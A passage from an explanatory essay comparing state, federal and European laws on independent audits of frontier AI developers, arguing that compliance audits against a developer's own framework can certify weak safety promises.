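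Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. From January 2028, they must also hire an outside auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer can still replace the auditor the next year after an unfavourable report.

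The auditor's main task is to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements on frameworks, disclosure and audits. The report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and disclose the methods used and any conflicts of interest. This information would fill some of the gaps that Staufer and colleagues found in voluntary evaluation reports. The auditor is entitled to see all material reasonably necessary for this work, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can forbid copying and restrict note-taking.

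Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, and it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so the developer initially decides which of the auditor's findings the state can read.

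The law does not fine a developer for an unfavourable report or stop it from releasing the model. But the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and $3 million for later ones, if a developer skips the audit, makes materially false statements about its risks or breaks its own framework. A report listing material deviations would be useful evidence in such a case. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

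### A clean audit of a weak promise

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, such as setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and using outside assessors. The law doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. Two made-up developers show how this could affect an audit:

| | Careful developer | Lax developer |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Ten outside biologists will test each model for six weeks. The company won't release it if it makes novices more than 10 percentage points more likely to succeed at a dangerous laboratory task | Staff will give each model a 200-question biology quiz. The company won't release it if it scores above 95% |
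| What the company did | Eight biologists tested the model for six weeks and measured an increase of 2 points | Staff gave the quiz, and the model scored 90% |
| What a university later found | An increase of 2 points | An increase of 30 points |
| Likely audit finding | Substantially complied, with one deviation listed | Substantially complied |

The lax developer gets the cleaner report even though its model is more dangerous. Its auditor might privately think the quiz is a terrible test, but the law calls for recommendations on how to comply better, not on how to write a stricter framework.

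The fines could make this worse, since a developer might break any precise promise it makes. If its framework contains ten testable promises and it has an independent 5% chance of breaking each, it has about a 40% chance of breaking at least one. With two promises, the chance is about 10%. The developer's lawyers may well suggest replacing "ten biologists" with "appropriate experts". A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

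The law does limit how weak a framework can be. One that ignored a required subject would not comply, and the developer has to describe how it takes account of standards and best practices. Publishing a weak framework would also attract criticism from organisations like SaferAI, which already score frameworks on their content. For a developer with a strict framework, the audit could be valuable, because outsiders would finally have a check on whether it kept its promises. Even so, passing the audit will mean very different things at different companies, because each is checked against its own framework.

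### California and Connecticut approve the assessors

California has so far focused on the supply of assessors. Under SB 813, one of two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which some governments now approve to assess AI. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an IVO must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing methods to do so. Working groups will help identify standards, and each IVO will report annually to the agency and the legislature.

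The second law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, writes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that only registered people and companies may offer or carry out AI audits once the law takes full effect. Kalkar and colleagues give 2029 as the deadline for registration. They also point out that SB 813 does not require anyone to buy an assessment from an IVO.

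California's definition of an IVO is therefore closer to risk measurement than Illinois's audit is, but participation is voluntary. An earlier draft gave developers a strong reason to take part. If someone sued over harm from a certified AI system, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. This would have written into law the kind of deference Lauren Edelman described in employment cases. The presumption doesn't appear in the official summary of the enacted law.

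A later draft, from June 2026, would have written the difference between compliance and safety into law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a new commission would have published two kinds of standard. Ordinary auditors would have checked whether a system met minimum legal requirements, and IVOs whether it went well beyond them and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety. The enacted summary drops the commission and leaves the choice of standards to the agency's process, so the standards will depend largely on what the working groups recommend.

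Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs. Companies may volunteer their AI systems for assessment against the state's risk standards. Kalkar and colleagues report that verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also gives the standards a lot of influence in court. Verification will help a judge assess a system's danger if the standards require evidence about its error rate, but not if they require only that the company have a risk register.

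Europe's voluntary code for general-purpose models comes closer to requiring a test of the model itself, since it normally calls for outside evaluators. Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by contrast, the provider may be allowed to check its own system or may need an outside body to do it, depending partly on whether official technical standards exist (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

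| | Who must buy an assessment | Who may carry it out | What the assessor has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers whose hiring software the law covers | An independent auditor | How often the software favours each sex and race |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | An independent auditor with expertise in frontier safety | Whether the developer substantially complied with the law and its own framework |
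| California, SB 813 | Nobody | An IVO that the state designates | What risks a system poses, by methods still to be settled |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Nobody | One of up to five approved IVOs | Whether a system meets the state's risk standards |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most advanced models, with exemptions | Qualified independent evaluators | How the model performs in tests for severe risks |

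Only New York requires the company to publish a measurement of how a system treats people, and that measurement covers one kind of harm. European law attaches much larger penalties to audits than American states have. Cen and Alur describe the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to have an independent audit every year and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Larger fines give companies more reason to take these audits seriously, but the audits still check compliance with legal duties. The platforms carry out the underlying risk assessments themselves.

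### Bills that could block a release

Congress has considered going further. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would have required very large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department. These IVOs would have verified that developers were reducing catastrophic risks, which is harder than checking whether they had followed their own frameworks. A discussion draft from June would have protected licensed IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That might attract more assessors, but it would give them less reason to be careful.

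By 4 December 2026 there were three main proposals, none of them law, according to the news site Transformer (*The strongest AI bills yet*): Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would not choose their assessors, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

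Requiring approval would also settle who benefits when the evidence is inconclusive. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and drops it only if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a laboratory trial finds that a model changes a novice's chance of making a toxin by between −5 and +25 percentage points, and the government considers any increase above 10 points too dangerous. With this result, the developer can release the model if the government must prove danger, but has to wait for a better trial if the developer must prove safety. Anthropic's biological tests in early 2026 were similarly inconclusive, so the presumption could decide many real releases.

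A developer that had to prove safety would have good reason to pay for a larger and more sensitive trial. Under Illinois's law, it could satisfy the auditor with an inconclusive trial if its framework promised only to run one. But if a regulator made approval depend on proof that nobody knows how to produce, it would block safe models along with dangerous ones.

### Whether to wait for standards

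The main practical objection to compulsory audits is that standards and qualified auditors don't yet exist. Several technology trade associations opposed the June draft of SB 813. Anthropic raised a version of this objection in 2024, when it expected the law to require outside testing eventually but thought it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". Researchers with no stake in avoiding audits describe the same problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

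In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) drew on audits that their firm, BABL AI, had carried out under New York's law. They found that compliance audits of AI lacked agreed practices, and warned that the quality of audits would be uneven if auditors had to invent their own procedures. Illinois will require audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards". Financial auditors can consult published standards, but the first auditors of frontier AI will have to work out much of what the phrase means.

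Supporters reply that waiting won't produce the standards, because few people will train for a job that nobody has to pay for. Anthropic's 2024 argument supports part of this reply, because the company wanted to build a trial testing regime to learn which standards worked. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory tests by qualified third parties, and for the government to block models that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He said the risks were now "clearly here". Anthropic would face such tests itself, but it already employs large safety teams and might pass more easily than a smaller competitor.

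New York's law tested part of the supporters' claim. It created a market for auditors, as Wright and colleagues had expected, and Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing organisations by late 2024. But the standards that emerged still let an auditor use random numbers. Because the law required an impact ratio, it produced people who could calculate one, but it gave them much less reason to find the missing applicants or test the employer's actual passing score.

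This suggests that Illinois will get auditors who are good at comparing a company's conduct with its framework. That skill is useful, but a developer that needs only a compliance report may not hire a virologist who can design a trial of a model's advice. The timing also makes better methods less likely, because Illinois's first audits can begin on 1 January 2028, the same day as California's deadline for setting up its process for IVOs. Illinois auditors may therefore settle into their own routines before California's standards have any effect.

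Lawmakers could require audits now while acknowledging that the methods are immature. Kalkar and colleagues propose that assessors write down their question, methods and evidence requirements before they begin, and that "insufficient evidence" be a valid result. A developer that withheld data would then get an inconclusive report rather than a clean one. The rule would also need to cover companies that use other firms' AI. When Michigan's state auditor examined the unemployment agency's algorithm, the agency depended on an outside developer for the data and failed to supply it completely or on time.

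Lam and colleagues argue that an audit needs a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, before regulators and customers can act on it. But someone assessing a new danger may only be able to list her concerns and say how unsure she is. A law could require both a yes-or-no answer on whether the company kept its promises and a separate estimate of the remaining risk. The lax developer's auditor would then have to report that the developer had kept its promise, but that a 200-question quiz was far too weak to show the model was safe.
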